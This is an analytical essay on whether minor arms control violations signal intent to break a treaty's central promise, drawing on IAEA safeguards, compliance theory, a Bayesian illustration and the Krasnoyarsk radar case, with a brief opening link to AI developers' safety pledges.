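# Do minor arms control breaches predict major defection? The record, and what it says about AI developers' pledges

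## What a small violation can and cannot reveal about intent

Arms control treaties ban or limit particular weapons, and most add lesser duties to that central promise. A state that renounces nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) also agrees to account for its nuclear material, submit reports and admit inspectors. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, they also agreed on where each could build its large early-warning radars. States break these lesser duties fairly often. Analysts have argued for decades about what such breaches mean, and especially about how much they should raise the estimate that the same party will break the central promise. Companies that develop advanced AI now raise a similar question because they have published safety pledges of their own, some of which are easy to keep while others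 could require them to delay or cancel a product.

A minor breach is a violation of a treaty or pledge that gives the violator little or no forbidden capability by itself, such as a late report or a radar in the wrong place. A major defection breaks the central promise, openly or in secret, for example when a state builds the banned weapon. Breakout is a major defection in which a state moves quickly from permitted or hidden preparations to the banned capability. These definitions are based on what the violator gains, whereas lawyers call a violation a material breach when it is serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end the treaty. A violation can therefore be blatant, and perhaps a material breach, yet have almost no military effect.

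Governments that negotiated these treaties had to decide how small a violation their monitoring needed to catch. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, trace the usual answer to the strategic arms talks of the 1970s. The two sides wanted to detect "militarily significant" violations early enough to respond and cancel the advantage the violator hoped for. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator in the Reagan administration, applied this standard in 1988, when he asked the Senate to approve the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He claimed high but not perfect confidence that the Soviet Union could not field a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States getting some indication of it.

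Nitze's standard is a guide to designing a monitoring system. It sets how large a violation inspectors and satellites must be able to find, but it doesn't cover how to interpret the smaller ones they also find. Podvig and Woolf add that both governments would have asked for an explanation of those smaller violations. A late report has no military significance, but it might still be evidence about intent.

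### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting, reporting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. They matter for understanding small breaches because they place routine duties on most of the world's states and leave a record of who performs them. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, sets out the procedure in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), which he wrote for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

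A state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and then submits accounting reports. A separate document for each facility sets how often inspectors visit and which parts of the site they may routinely enter. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they find, review surveillance camera recordings and take samples. The agency compares the results with satellite images, scientific publications and information from other governments, including intelligence.

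The agency has to check that the state's declaration is both correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to establish, because finding a secret plant usually takes intelligence capabilities that the agency does not have. An Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement based on a model from the 1990s, gives the agency more information and wider access. UNIDIR counts eight cases of non-compliance that had come before the agency's governing Board by 2020. None of the eight states had a protocol in force at the time, though the earliest cases came before the protocol existed.

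The agency treats a refusal of access as more serious than a small discrepancy in the records, even before it knows the reason for either. A discrepancy is a modest inconsistency, such as a difference between a facility's records and an inspector's observations, or an unexplained event on a camera recording. If it involves a significant quantity of material, it becomes a possible anomaly and goes to the Director General. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Other events count as anomalies whatever the quantity. These include unreported changes to a plant's design that affect safeguards, traces of undeclared material in a sample, satellite images of a possible secret facility, and the denial or restriction of an inspector's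 access. For judging intent, access refusal means denying, delaying or restricting entry, sampling or questions without good reason.

In every case the state first gets a chance to explain. If its explanation does not satisfy the inspectors, they write evaluation reports in teams, and the Director General reports to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply, calls on it to correct the failure and may send the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Under the agency's Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but under the model safeguards agreement it "may", and in practice the Board uses its discretion. The Board's own penalties are light, chiefly the loss of technical assistance and of membership privileges.

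That discretion makes the record harder to use as evidence. Non-compliance, as the agency's glossary defines it, ranges from diverting nuclear material to breaking record-keeping rules. Whether a lapse is called non-compliance depends partly on how serious it is and partly on a vote among governments.

### Why parties break small rules

A breach on its own rarely identifies its cause. At least seven explanations compete, and several can hold at once:

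- The party is preparing a major defection, and the breach is part of the work or a by-product of hiding it.
- It is probing, that is, testing how the other side reacts before it goes any further. After the first strategic arms agreement of 1972, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work, although both sides had promised not to obstruct each other's monitoring by deliberate concealment. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, judge that each superpower expected a certain amount of this from the other.
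- It is hedging. Its leaders have not decided to defect but want to shorten the road in case they do.
- The rule was inconvenient. Podvig and Woolf give this as the reason why the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the 1972 treaty did not allow it.
- The party cannot do any better. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the member states had fully met their duty to report annual consumption. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do it.
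- The text is ambiguous, and the party reads it in its own favour.
- An agency acts without its leaders. A weapons laboratory or a branch of the armed forces may break a rule that the head of government means to keep, or has never heard of.

Hedging makes prediction difficult because the intention that observers want to infer does not exist yet. Ambiguity is a different problem, because it can make good faith and bad faith look the same from outside. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based missile defence while staying within the 1972 treaty's ban on testing certain "components". It set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each planned test against an intricate set of internal rules. Chayes and Chayes report that the unit applied those rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and they depended on features, such as limits on power, that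 an outsider could not necessarily observe. A Soviet analyst might well have concluded that the United States was testing forbidden components, and would have had no way to check the American account.

### Are most breaches innocent?

Chayes and Chayes, two American specialists in international law, hold that states seldom violate treaties deliberately. They trace most violations to ambiguous language, limited capacity and the years needed for the social and economic changes that many treaties require.

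They do not claim to have proved this. They concede that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and that "states generally comply" is as much an assumption as the realist view that states comply only when it suits them. They prefer their assumption because it is more useful to people who want to improve compliance. They also find it plausible because governments save effort by following a settled rule, they negotiated the treaty to fit their interests, and their officials feel some obligation to obey the law.

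Chayes and Chayes compare treaty compliance to obeying a speed limit. American police tolerate average speeds of perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the practical task is to keep violations within acceptable bounds. Late and missing reports usually fall within those bounds. They reflect a low priority or a weak bureaucracy, and because reporting is not central to most treaty bargains, the other parties can treat the lapse as "technical". Where the regime could not function without accurate data, as with the Montreal Protocol, the parties worked hard to get it. Chayes and Chayes also describe how governments identify more serious violations, by pressing the suspected party for reasons and removing its excuses one by one until it must either conform or defy the rule openly. If that is right, an observer learns little about intent from the first lapse and more from how the party responds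 to questioning.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but dispute the reason. States choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. The article illustrates how this can mislead with a story about a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district without cuts, counts about equally few wrong notes, and concludes that rehearsals waste money. She overlooks the likelihood that her own district's orchestras switched to easier music.

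The depth of a treaty is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Under a shallow treaty, even an unpunished violator gains almost nothing, so nearly every state complies. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of mutual restraint, so sustaining the treaty requires heavier punishment. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would otherwise set tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

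The Cold War agreements fit this picture fairly well. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of American launchers for long-range land-based missiles at the existing level and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. Its 1979 successor left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Terms like these are easy to comply with. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and Downs and colleagues describe it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers came out close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Neither the treaty's vague passages nor a lack of money or skill explains a ship of the wrong weight. The American ships also show that a breach can be deliberate without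 being a step towards abandoning the treaty.

The INF Treaty of 1987 and the START treaty of 1991 are difficult evidence for this side, because they brought deep cuts without much provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts are measured against what the Soviet Union would otherwise have built, and that its political system has since disappeared. Podvig and Woolf report wide agreement that relations changed first and the treaties followed. Downs and colleagues' reply is reasonable, but it shows how much the argument depends on guesses about what states would have done without a treaty.

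The two sides disagree mainly about whether treaties need enforcement. Their views on what small breaches reveal are compatible. Innocent lapses may be so common that a single one proves little, and a clean record may also prove little if it was easy to keep. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases of a commitment so inconvenient that compliance was seriously in doubt. They use it to support the view that wilful violation is rare. It supports their critics at least as well, because commitments that are rarely inconvenient rarely test a state's willingness to comply. Neither side followed individual states from their small breaches to their later conduct, so the dispute doesn't settle whether the first predicts the second.

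### After detection

Fred Iklé was an American strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Arms Control Wonk (2011) remembers him as a thoughtful sceptic of arms control. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state that expects to gain more from a violation than it would lose by being caught. A would-be violator has to consider world opinion and the political reaction of the injured country. That country may also take military steps to restore the position it would have held without the agreement, and may then go further.

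Iklé's central claim in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), as quoted in the Foreign Service Journal (2009), is that whether a violator gains in the end depends only on the consequences of a detected violation. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls the title's question the fundamental one in arms control compliance. Nitze's standard depends on an answer to it, because early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it.

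When a small breach has no consequences, careless and scheming parties will both commit it, so observers can infer little about intent from any single case. A party that commits a breach even though it reliably brings consequences probably has a strong reason or poor control over its own officials. A violator that meets no response also learns something about how the other side treats breaches, which may affect what it does next.

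### How far a breach should move the estimate

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the exact size of the adjustment that a piece of evidence warrants. It is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds of defection after the breach = odds before the breach × likelihood ratio

The odds before the breach come from the base rate, which is the share of all parties that go on to a major defection, before anyone knows anything about their breaches. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears among parties that later defect than among those that do not:

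likelihood ratio = P(sign | party will defect) ÷ P(sign | party will not defect)

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 parties sign a treaty and 5 of them will defect, so the starting odds of defection are 1:19. If 4 of the 5 future defectors file late reports, and so do 38 of the other 95 parties, late filing is twice as common among future defectors (80 per cent against 40). The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and the odds that a late filer will defect are 2:19. Of the 42 late filers, 4 will defect, or about 10 per cent. Now suppose that 4 of the 5 future defectors refuse access to inspectors, but only 4 of the other 95 parties do. The likelihood ratio is then 19, and the odds that a party refusing access will defect are even.

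| Sign (invented figures) | Among 5 defectors | Among 95 others | Likelihood ratio | Chance of defection with the sign | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late reports | 4 | 38 | 2 | 4 in 42, about 10% | 1 in 58, about 2% |
| Access refusal | 4 | 4 | 19 | 4 in 8, 50% | 1 in 92, about 1% |

The defectors' figures are the same in both rows. The rows differ only because honest parties often file late but seldom turn inspectors away. A false alarm is a warning with no defection behind it, and late reports produce 38 of them against 4 for refused access. A miss is a defection with no recognised warning, and each sign produces one. An analyst who studied only the five defectors would find each sign in 80 per cent of cases and would rate them equally useful. This mistake is a constant risk in a field whose best-known cases are the ones that went wrong.

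The base rate matters as much as the sign. If only 1 party in 100 were going to defect, a refusal of access with the same likelihood ratio of 19 would leave the chance of defection at about 16 per cent. The ratios for two signs can be multiplied only if the signs occur independently within each group. For a party that files late and also refuses access, multiplying would give 2 × 19 = 38, which at a base rate of 1 in 20 means odds of 2 to 1 in favour of defection. But lateness and refusal will often be linked, because a disorganised ministry that misses deadlines is likely to mishandle inspectors' visits too. Real ratios are also much rougher than these invented ones, because so few states have broken the central promise of a treaty that reclassifying a single case can change the ratio substantially.

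The base rate also changes over time. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow argues that states use a treaty's overall record to judge how likely others are to comply, and revise that judgement as violations come to light or as years pass without any. Where states restrain themselves in return for the restraint of others, he expects a poor record to make further cheating more likely, and he finds strong support for this in data on violations of the nuclear nonproliferation regime. A breach may therefore raise the odds that another party defects, even if it reveals nothing about the intentions of the party that committed it.

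## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

In about 1981, the Soviet Union began building a large radar in central Siberia, at a site where its missile defence treaty with the United States did not allow one. American intelligence found the radar in 1983, and the Soviet government took six years to admit the violation. The case is unusually good evidence on what a small breach reveals, because American officials argued openly over what the radar meant, and Soviet officials wrote about it among themselves while their diplomats kept denying the violation. The treaty also stayed in force for more than twelve years after the admission, long enough to see whether a larger violation followed.

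### What the treaty banned

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. In Article I, the treaty's central promise, each agreed not to deploy a missile defence of its whole territory or "provide a base" for one. The treaty allowed each country two small defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 launchers at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its launchers around Moscow. The US Congress voted to close the American site, in North Dakota, a day after it became fully operational in 1975.

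Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) describe different motives on the two sides in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study for the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy. American officials thought that if both countries remained vulnerable to a devastating counter-attack, neither would gain by striking first. Soviet leaders doubted that their defensive technology was good enough and welcomed a treaty that let them concentrate on offensive missiles.

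A nationwide defence needs interceptors, launchers, and radars that can follow incoming warheads. The negotiators worried most about the radars because a state could make interceptors and launchers in secret, store them, and deploy them fairly quickly. A large phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, so it can follow many objects at once. The Soviet Union needed five to seven years to build one, and it was too large to hide from satellites. Limits on these radars therefore gave each side years of warning before the other could break out of the treaty.

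Both sides also wanted such radars for a legitimate purpose, early warning of a missile attack. Article VI(b) therefore allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border that faces outward can detect approaching missiles but, as Podvig and Woolf explain, it cannot track them as they fly on over the country or guide interceptors towards them. An inland radar that faces across national territory might do both and could help to run a nationwide defence, but it would defend very little without the other parts of that defence.

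The treaty set no such limits on radars for tracking satellites and other objects in space. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve any other large radars, then only for advance notice of them, but the Soviet side refused both.

### Discovery and denial

In July 1983 American intelligence discovered two buildings under construction north of the city of Krasnoyarsk. When finished, the transmitter building was about 55 metres tall and the receiver building about 82. They stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. According to Koch and colleagues, Soviet leaders had reportedly decided to build the radar in 1979 and construction had started by 1981 or 1982, so American intelligence had missed the site for a year or more.

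The United States raised the matter that autumn in the Standing Consultative Commission, a confidential forum the treaty had created for compliance questions. Soviet delegates answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that in any case nobody could judge its compliance before it began to operate. According to Podvig and Woolf, the delegates also proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have covered the site.

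The Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking space objects was weak from the start. A space-tracking radar would tilt its face upward, but the face at Krasnoyarsk pointed towards the horizon and could not cover the sky directly overhead. The radar was also far larger than space tracking required. Its design matched other new Soviet early-warning radars, and its site filled a gap in their coverage. Even critics of the Reagan administration's arms control policy rejected the Soviet explanation, and Soviet delegates eventually conceded in the Commission that the radar would be poorly suited to tracking space objects.

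The administration hardened its published judgement of the radar. In January 1984 it told Congress that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty, and in February 1985 it dropped the words "almost certainly". By December 1988 it was calling the radar a significant violation of a central element of the treaty.

In March 1983, four months before the radar was discovered, President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a missile defence of American territory. The treaty banned deploying such a defence. Podvig and Woolf point out that the charge against the Soviet Union helped the administration answer the programme's opponents, and was part of a wider effort to put political pressure on Moscow by questioning its compliance record. Soviet officials therefore had some reason to doubt American motives, though this did not affect whether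 the radar was legal.

### The counter-charges over Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union also complained about American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in northern England. Both stations predated the treaty, which exempted existing stations. In 1983 the United States ordered a large phased-array radar for Thule, which began working in 1987, and it planned another for Fylingdales. The Soviet Union argued that these were new radars of a restricted type in forbidden places, since neither site is on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising stations it was entitled to keep.

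Podvig and Woolf grant the complaint "some technical merit", and the Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed about it. Gerard Smith, their chief negotiator, thought the new radars at Thule and Fylingdales were probably both violations, but Sidney Graybeal, another member of his delegation, defended them. In 1987 John Rhinelander, the delegation's legal adviser, put Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70 on a scale from zero (full compliance) to 100 (the clearest possible violation).

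The legal dispute was less clear-cut than the one over Krasnoyarsk, partly because the treaty did not specify what modernising an old station could include. The American government had also said openly what the two radars were for. But the cases were alike militarily, because both stations were too far from the United States to help much in defending it. A Soviet analyst who treated every badly placed radar as a sign of breakout would have had to conclude that the United States was also preparing to break out, and SDI would have strengthened that conclusion.

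In October 1985 Soviet negotiators proposed to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped theirs at Thule and Fylingdales. The United States refused and insisted that the Soviet Union take the radar down.

### The visit of 1987

In late summer 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US House of Representatives visit the site, where they found an unfinished shell. According to Podvig and Woolf, they reported that the radar's location and orientation conflicted with the treaty, and they doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space. They also largely agreed that it would not be suited to managing a missile-defence battle. Their technical adviser thought it would work as an early-warning radar, though a rather poor one.

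Koch and colleagues also criticise the visitors for claiming that the radar could not yet be a violation at such an early stage of construction. They have the better argument on this point. The siting rule existed to protect years of warning time, which a state uses up as it builds, so a rule that applied only to finished radars would have given the other side no notice.

Gorbachev announced a halt to construction in October 1987, soon after the visit. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to October 1988, but the earlier date fits better with an American memorandum from July 1988, which mentions a Soviet claim to have stopped construction and some evidence that the claim was true.

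### The argument over material breach

That memorandum concerned whether to declare the radar a material breach, the legal ground for suspending the treaty. Reagan's advisers disagreed, and the administration could not put off the decision much longer because the treaty required a review every five years and the next was due by October 1988. In *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, the national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent the president a National Security Council staff summary of the arguments before a meeting on 6 July.

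International law defines a material breach as the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose. Experts from all the agencies agreed that the rule on large radars was essential. Most thought the radar was a material breach, since the work already done had eroded the warning time. A minority thought it was too late to upgrade the charge to material breach. The United States had known about the radar for years and had already called it a serious violation. The Soviet Union had hinted that it would take the radar down as part of a new treaty on strategic weapons.

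Officials who wanted the declaration called it the only honest course. They asked how a later administration would deal with serious but less clear-cut violations if this one could not use the term for so plain a case. They also feared that Moscow would take silence as a sign that the United States did not take compliance seriously.

Their opponents had a practical objection. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and the United States could already respond in any way the treaty allowed. A declaration might therefore look like the first step toward American withdrawal and provoke Congress into passing laws to prevent it, and those laws could restrict SDI. If no action followed, the declaration would only make the United States look weak.

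Koch and colleagues report that the Office of the Secretary of Defense hoped the declaration would prepare the way for ending the treaty, while the State Department strongly opposed it. The White House compromised. It never made the declaration, but it said the violation would continue to raise the question of material breach until the Soviet Union corrected it. At the review conference in August, the American delegation announced that there could be no new treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood.

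Most of the government's experts thought the radar was serious enough to justify ending a treaty, but nobody had identified a military response it required.

### The admission

The Soviet Union improved its offers as the United States turned them down. In 1988 Gorbachev offered to dismantle the radar's equipment, but not its buildings, if both sides promised not to withdraw from the treaty. That September he proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research. In September 1989 he wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions.

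The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went further in a speech to the Soviet parliament the next month. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* quotes him saying that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He also implied that the armed forces had misled civilian leaders, who had needed years to learn the whole truth. He added that the Soviet Union now had the right to insist on a clear answer about the American stations in Greenland and England.

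Demolition was slow. It had not started by February 1990, and in 1992 the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what was left into a furniture factory. According to press reports in early 1993, the receiver building had been cut down from nineteen storeys to five. Satellite photographs from 2017 show that the radar is completely gone.

Shevardnadze's account of the armed forces' role does not fit the record well. According to Koch and colleagues, the Defence Ministry, the Radioelectronic Ministry and the government's Military-Industrial Commission jointly proposed the site, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved it. Andrei Gromyko, then foreign minister, reportedly knew all about it.

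The new leaders may not have known the radar's history when they took office in 1985. But on 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the staff of the party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the construction contradicted Article VI(b) because the antenna faced into the country. He added that Soviet officials had told the Americans many times that the radar was for monitoring space, and that the Americans disputed this. The note does not prove that Shevardnadze had read it, but eleven months later he signed a paper on how to bargain over the radar. By then he had known of the American objections for more than two years.

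### Preparation or convenience?

Officials and analysts in the 1980s mostly agreed that the radar broke the rule, but they disagreed about why the Soviet Union had broken it. Some thought the radar was part of preparations for a nationwide missile defence, the major defection that the treaty existed to prevent. The administration wrote in its December 1985 report that the radar and other Soviet activities suggested that the country "may be preparing" such a defence. The other activities included tests of air-defence missiles and of radars that the Americans thought movable. In private, Defense Department officials went further. They dismissed the idea that cost had determined the site, and thought the site was ideal for managing a missile-defence battle in combination with the other new radars.

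Twenty senators set out the technical case in a letter that Powell passed to Reagan. They wrote that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar in the American system planned in 1969. It stood near several fields of long-range missiles, which a missile defence would protect. Soviet planners had also given up at least six minutes of warning by placing it so far inland. The senators asked, in effect, why the planners would accept that loss if the radar's only purpose was warning.

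Others thought the radar was meant for early warning and had been sited for convenience. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no doubt that it was a violation, and in June 1986 judged that its primary mission was to detect and track missiles, closing the last gap in Soviet coverage. The agency's analysts were divided over whether it had a more ambitious purpose. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986), a New York Times report, quotes a written answer to Congress by Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence. Gates explained that such radars were fixed, open to direct attack, and liable to be left unable to track missiles when nuclear explosions disturbed the atmosphere, so he doubted that a defence that depended on a few of them would be "worth having". His colleague Lawrence Gershwin told a hearing that the radar could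 pass tracking data to a missile defence, but that this did not necessarily mean the Soviet Union intended to build one. Gates said the agency nevertheless remained concerned about the Soviet potential to deploy a widespread defence.

Much of the evidence that each camp cited fitted both explanations, since a planner could have wanted a powerful radar in Siberia either to support a nationwide defence or to close the north-eastern gap cheaply. The radar's design was more informative. It reportedly operated at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency used by modern radars for managing missile defences. Such a low frequency suits long-range detection, but it makes tracking less precise and the radar easier to blind with nuclear explosions. The American visitors of 1987 saw ordinary windows on most floors, dependence on outside power and no protection against blast. These features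 would be unlikely in a radar meant to direct a nuclear battle, but unremarkable in an early-warning radar, which only has to work until it has raised the alarm.

Soviet accounts give the motive, which the senators could not see. In a 1993 history of the affair that Koch and colleagues draw on, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov wrote that planners first chose a site at Norilsk, in the far north of Siberia. A radar there would have closed the gap and complied with the treaty. But Norilsk stands on permafrost, so construction would have been difficult and expensive, and the radar would have been inconvenient to supply and run even with new road and rail links. The planners moved the site south, knowing that this would break the treaty. They expected the United States to find the radar quickly and treat it as a technical violation.

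This account is open to doubt because former officials have reason to prefer a story about saving money to one about preparing for nuclear war. But it also admits a deliberate breach, which does not flatter them, and Katayev's note supports it. He wrote that the antenna faced inward to cover the north-eastern direction of missile threat, which is an early-warning task. He was writing privately, three years before the public admission, and he conceded the violation in the same note, so he does not seem to have been slanting the facts in his government's favour.

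The paper that Shevardnadze signed is weaker evidence. *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987) went to the party leadership shortly before a summit with Reagan. Its six signatories, who included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, listed the concessions they might offer over Krasnoyarsk. They rejected "all other" American accusations as false, including the charge that the Soviet Union was laying the foundation for a nationwide defence. A denial made to colleagues is more credible than one made to an opponent, but the six were agreeing on a negotiating line, and a secret programme would not necessarily appear in such a paper.

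Koch and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the exact reasons for the breach. They suggest that Soviet leaders may have wanted both a cheaper warning radar and a useful part of a future missile defence. Nothing in the Soviet papers rules out such a hedge. But the breach is weak evidence of one, because the saving from not building at Norilsk was reason enough to break the rule, and nobody who wanted the radar for fighting a nuclear war seems to have influenced its design.

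### Why the Soviet Union gave way

Koch and colleagues think the Soviet Union gave up the radar mainly because the United States demanded for six years that it come down and accepted nothing less. They rank Gorbachev's arrival in power second. Podvig and Woolf give more weight to what both governments wanted. By 1989 the two sides had concluded the INF Treaty and made progress on START, which would cut long-range weapons. American officials had reportedly warned that START would struggle in the Senate while the radar remained. Gorbachev had made nuclear disarmament a large part of his programme, so keeping the radar would have done him more harm than giving it up. Podvig and Woolf think the American demands may have been too harsh, but accept that firmness probably helped to protect the ABM Treaty and win ratification of the later treaties.

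The details that Koch and colleagues report make their ranking hard to accept. The United States did little to punish the violation. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of the unratified 1979 treaty on strategic arms, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general, and he adopted no response specific to the radar. The main diplomatic threat was to sign no new agreements until the Soviet Union complied with the old ones. Reagan stated it in March 1987 but signed the INF Treaty nine months later. American policy towards the radar was much the same in 1984 as in 1989, so it cannot explain why the Soviet position changed in between. The aims of Gorbachev's government can explain the change, since it wanted better relations with the West, lower military spending and more control over the armed forces.

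American firmness helps explain how far the Soviet Union gave way. Soviet negotiators proposed a mutual freeze, a partial dismantling and a change of use before they agreed to demolition, and a less stubborn American government might have settled for any of these. American restraint also mattered. Podvig and Woolf note that the United States did not respond by leaving the treaty. If it had, Gorbachev would have had no agreement to save by demolishing the radar.

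Soviet planners expected the radar to be discovered, and, as Iklé's argument would predict, this did not deter them. But they failed to foresee that a US administration would keep raising the subject for years.

### The defence that never came

Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia after it built a nationwide defence. Both kept and modernised the permitted system around Moscow. In its report on compliance during 1998, the United States listed no questions about how the former Soviet states were observing the treaty.

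The alarm over Krasnoyarsk was false as a prediction that the Soviet Union would break the treaty's central promise, although the Soviet collapse in 1991 cut short the record of the government that had built the radar. The warning would still have been sound if American pressure had prevented a breakout, but the timing makes that unlikely. A breakout would have required large numbers of interceptors and guidance radars. In 1988, with the dispute still unresolved, a Defense Department spokesman said there was no sign that the Soviet Union was mass-producing either beyond the needs of the Moscow system. The breach was not a sign of breakout, even though it was deliberate, approved at the top and covered by a lie that Soviet diplomats repeated for years.

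The United States was the party that eventually left the treaty. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal under Article XV, which allowed a party to leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the treaty ended six months later. This was a lawful withdrawal, not a defection, and Koch and colleagues stress that it had nothing to do with the radar. Soviet analysts could not have foreseen it by studying the construction at Thule and Fylingdales. They would have learned more from Reagan's speech of March 1983, in which he openly called for the kind of defence that the treaty prohibited.

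## American charges of Soviet cheating and the hidden biological weapons programme

The Krasnoyarsk radar was one of several Soviet arms control violations that the United States alleged. In 1983 Congress required the president to report on whether the Soviet Union was keeping its arms control agreements, and Reagan sent the first report on 23 January 1984. Two more followed in 1985 and another in March 1987. Reagan and his officials argued that the violations formed a pattern, so that small ones were a reason to suspect larger ones, and their suspicion about biological weapons was correct.

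The fact sheet that accompanied the first report, now published by the Reagan Library (1984), set out findings on seven subjects.

| Subject | Agreement | Finding in January 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme; supply and use of toxins in Asia | Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Geneva Protocol (1925) | Repeated violation |
| Inadequate notice of a large military exercise in 1981 | Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Violation |
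| Krasnoyarsk radar | ABM Treaty (1972) | Almost certain violation |
| Encrypted missile test data | SALT II (1979) | Violation |
| SS-25 as a second new long-range missile | SALT II | Probable violation |
| Deployment of the SS-16 missile | SALT II | Probable violation |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Likely violation |

The United States had signed but not ratified the test ban treaty and SALT II, the second strategic arms agreement. The Helsinki Final Act was a political commitment with no legal force. The administration itself described the evidence as ambiguous on three of the seven subjects: the SS-25, the SS-16 and the nuclear tests.

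### The argument from pattern

The fact sheet described an "expanding pattern" of violations or possible violations and gave two reasons to worry about it. Known violations could have military consequences, and they were also grounds for suspecting others that the United States had not detected. The second reason bears on prediction because it treats a breach of one rule as evidence about conduct that nobody has observed.

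The list grew quickly, and by February 1985 officials had reached judgements on nineteen issues, according to the presidential directive *NSDD 161*. Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, from March 1987, contains an unusually clear example of the argument that conduct over minor breaches casts doubt on larger commitments. Soviet underground nuclear tests had regularly released radioactive debris that drifted across the Soviet border, in breach of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Reagan granted that the debris posed no calculable health risk and that the releases had no apparent military significance. But Soviet officials had refused to discuss them, and he thought this called into question their sincerity about arms control in general.

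The same report shows how officials combined weak evidence. They examined five Soviet activities related to missile defence. They were sure the radar was a violation, but called the evidence ambiguous on two others and insufficient for a full assessment on the remaining two. They attached their 1985 warning about a nationwide defence to each finding. The five activities were far from independent, since they were all part of one country's work on air and missile defence, some of which the treaty allowed. So an analyst who multiplied their likelihood ratios would have overstated the danger.

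The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a bipartisan panel that advised the president, made the longest version of the argument. Its study, *A Quarter Century of Soviet Compliance Practices Under Arms Control Commitments*, took a year, covered 1958 to 1983, and went to Reagan in December 1983. Ten months later he released a summary, and only under pressure from conservative senators. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, the committee found "material breaches" of half of the 26 agreements it examined. One of these was the 1936 Montreux Convention on the Turkish straits, which the United States had never signed. In his covering letter, published by the Reagan Library (1984), Reagan noted that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the study's methods or conclusions.

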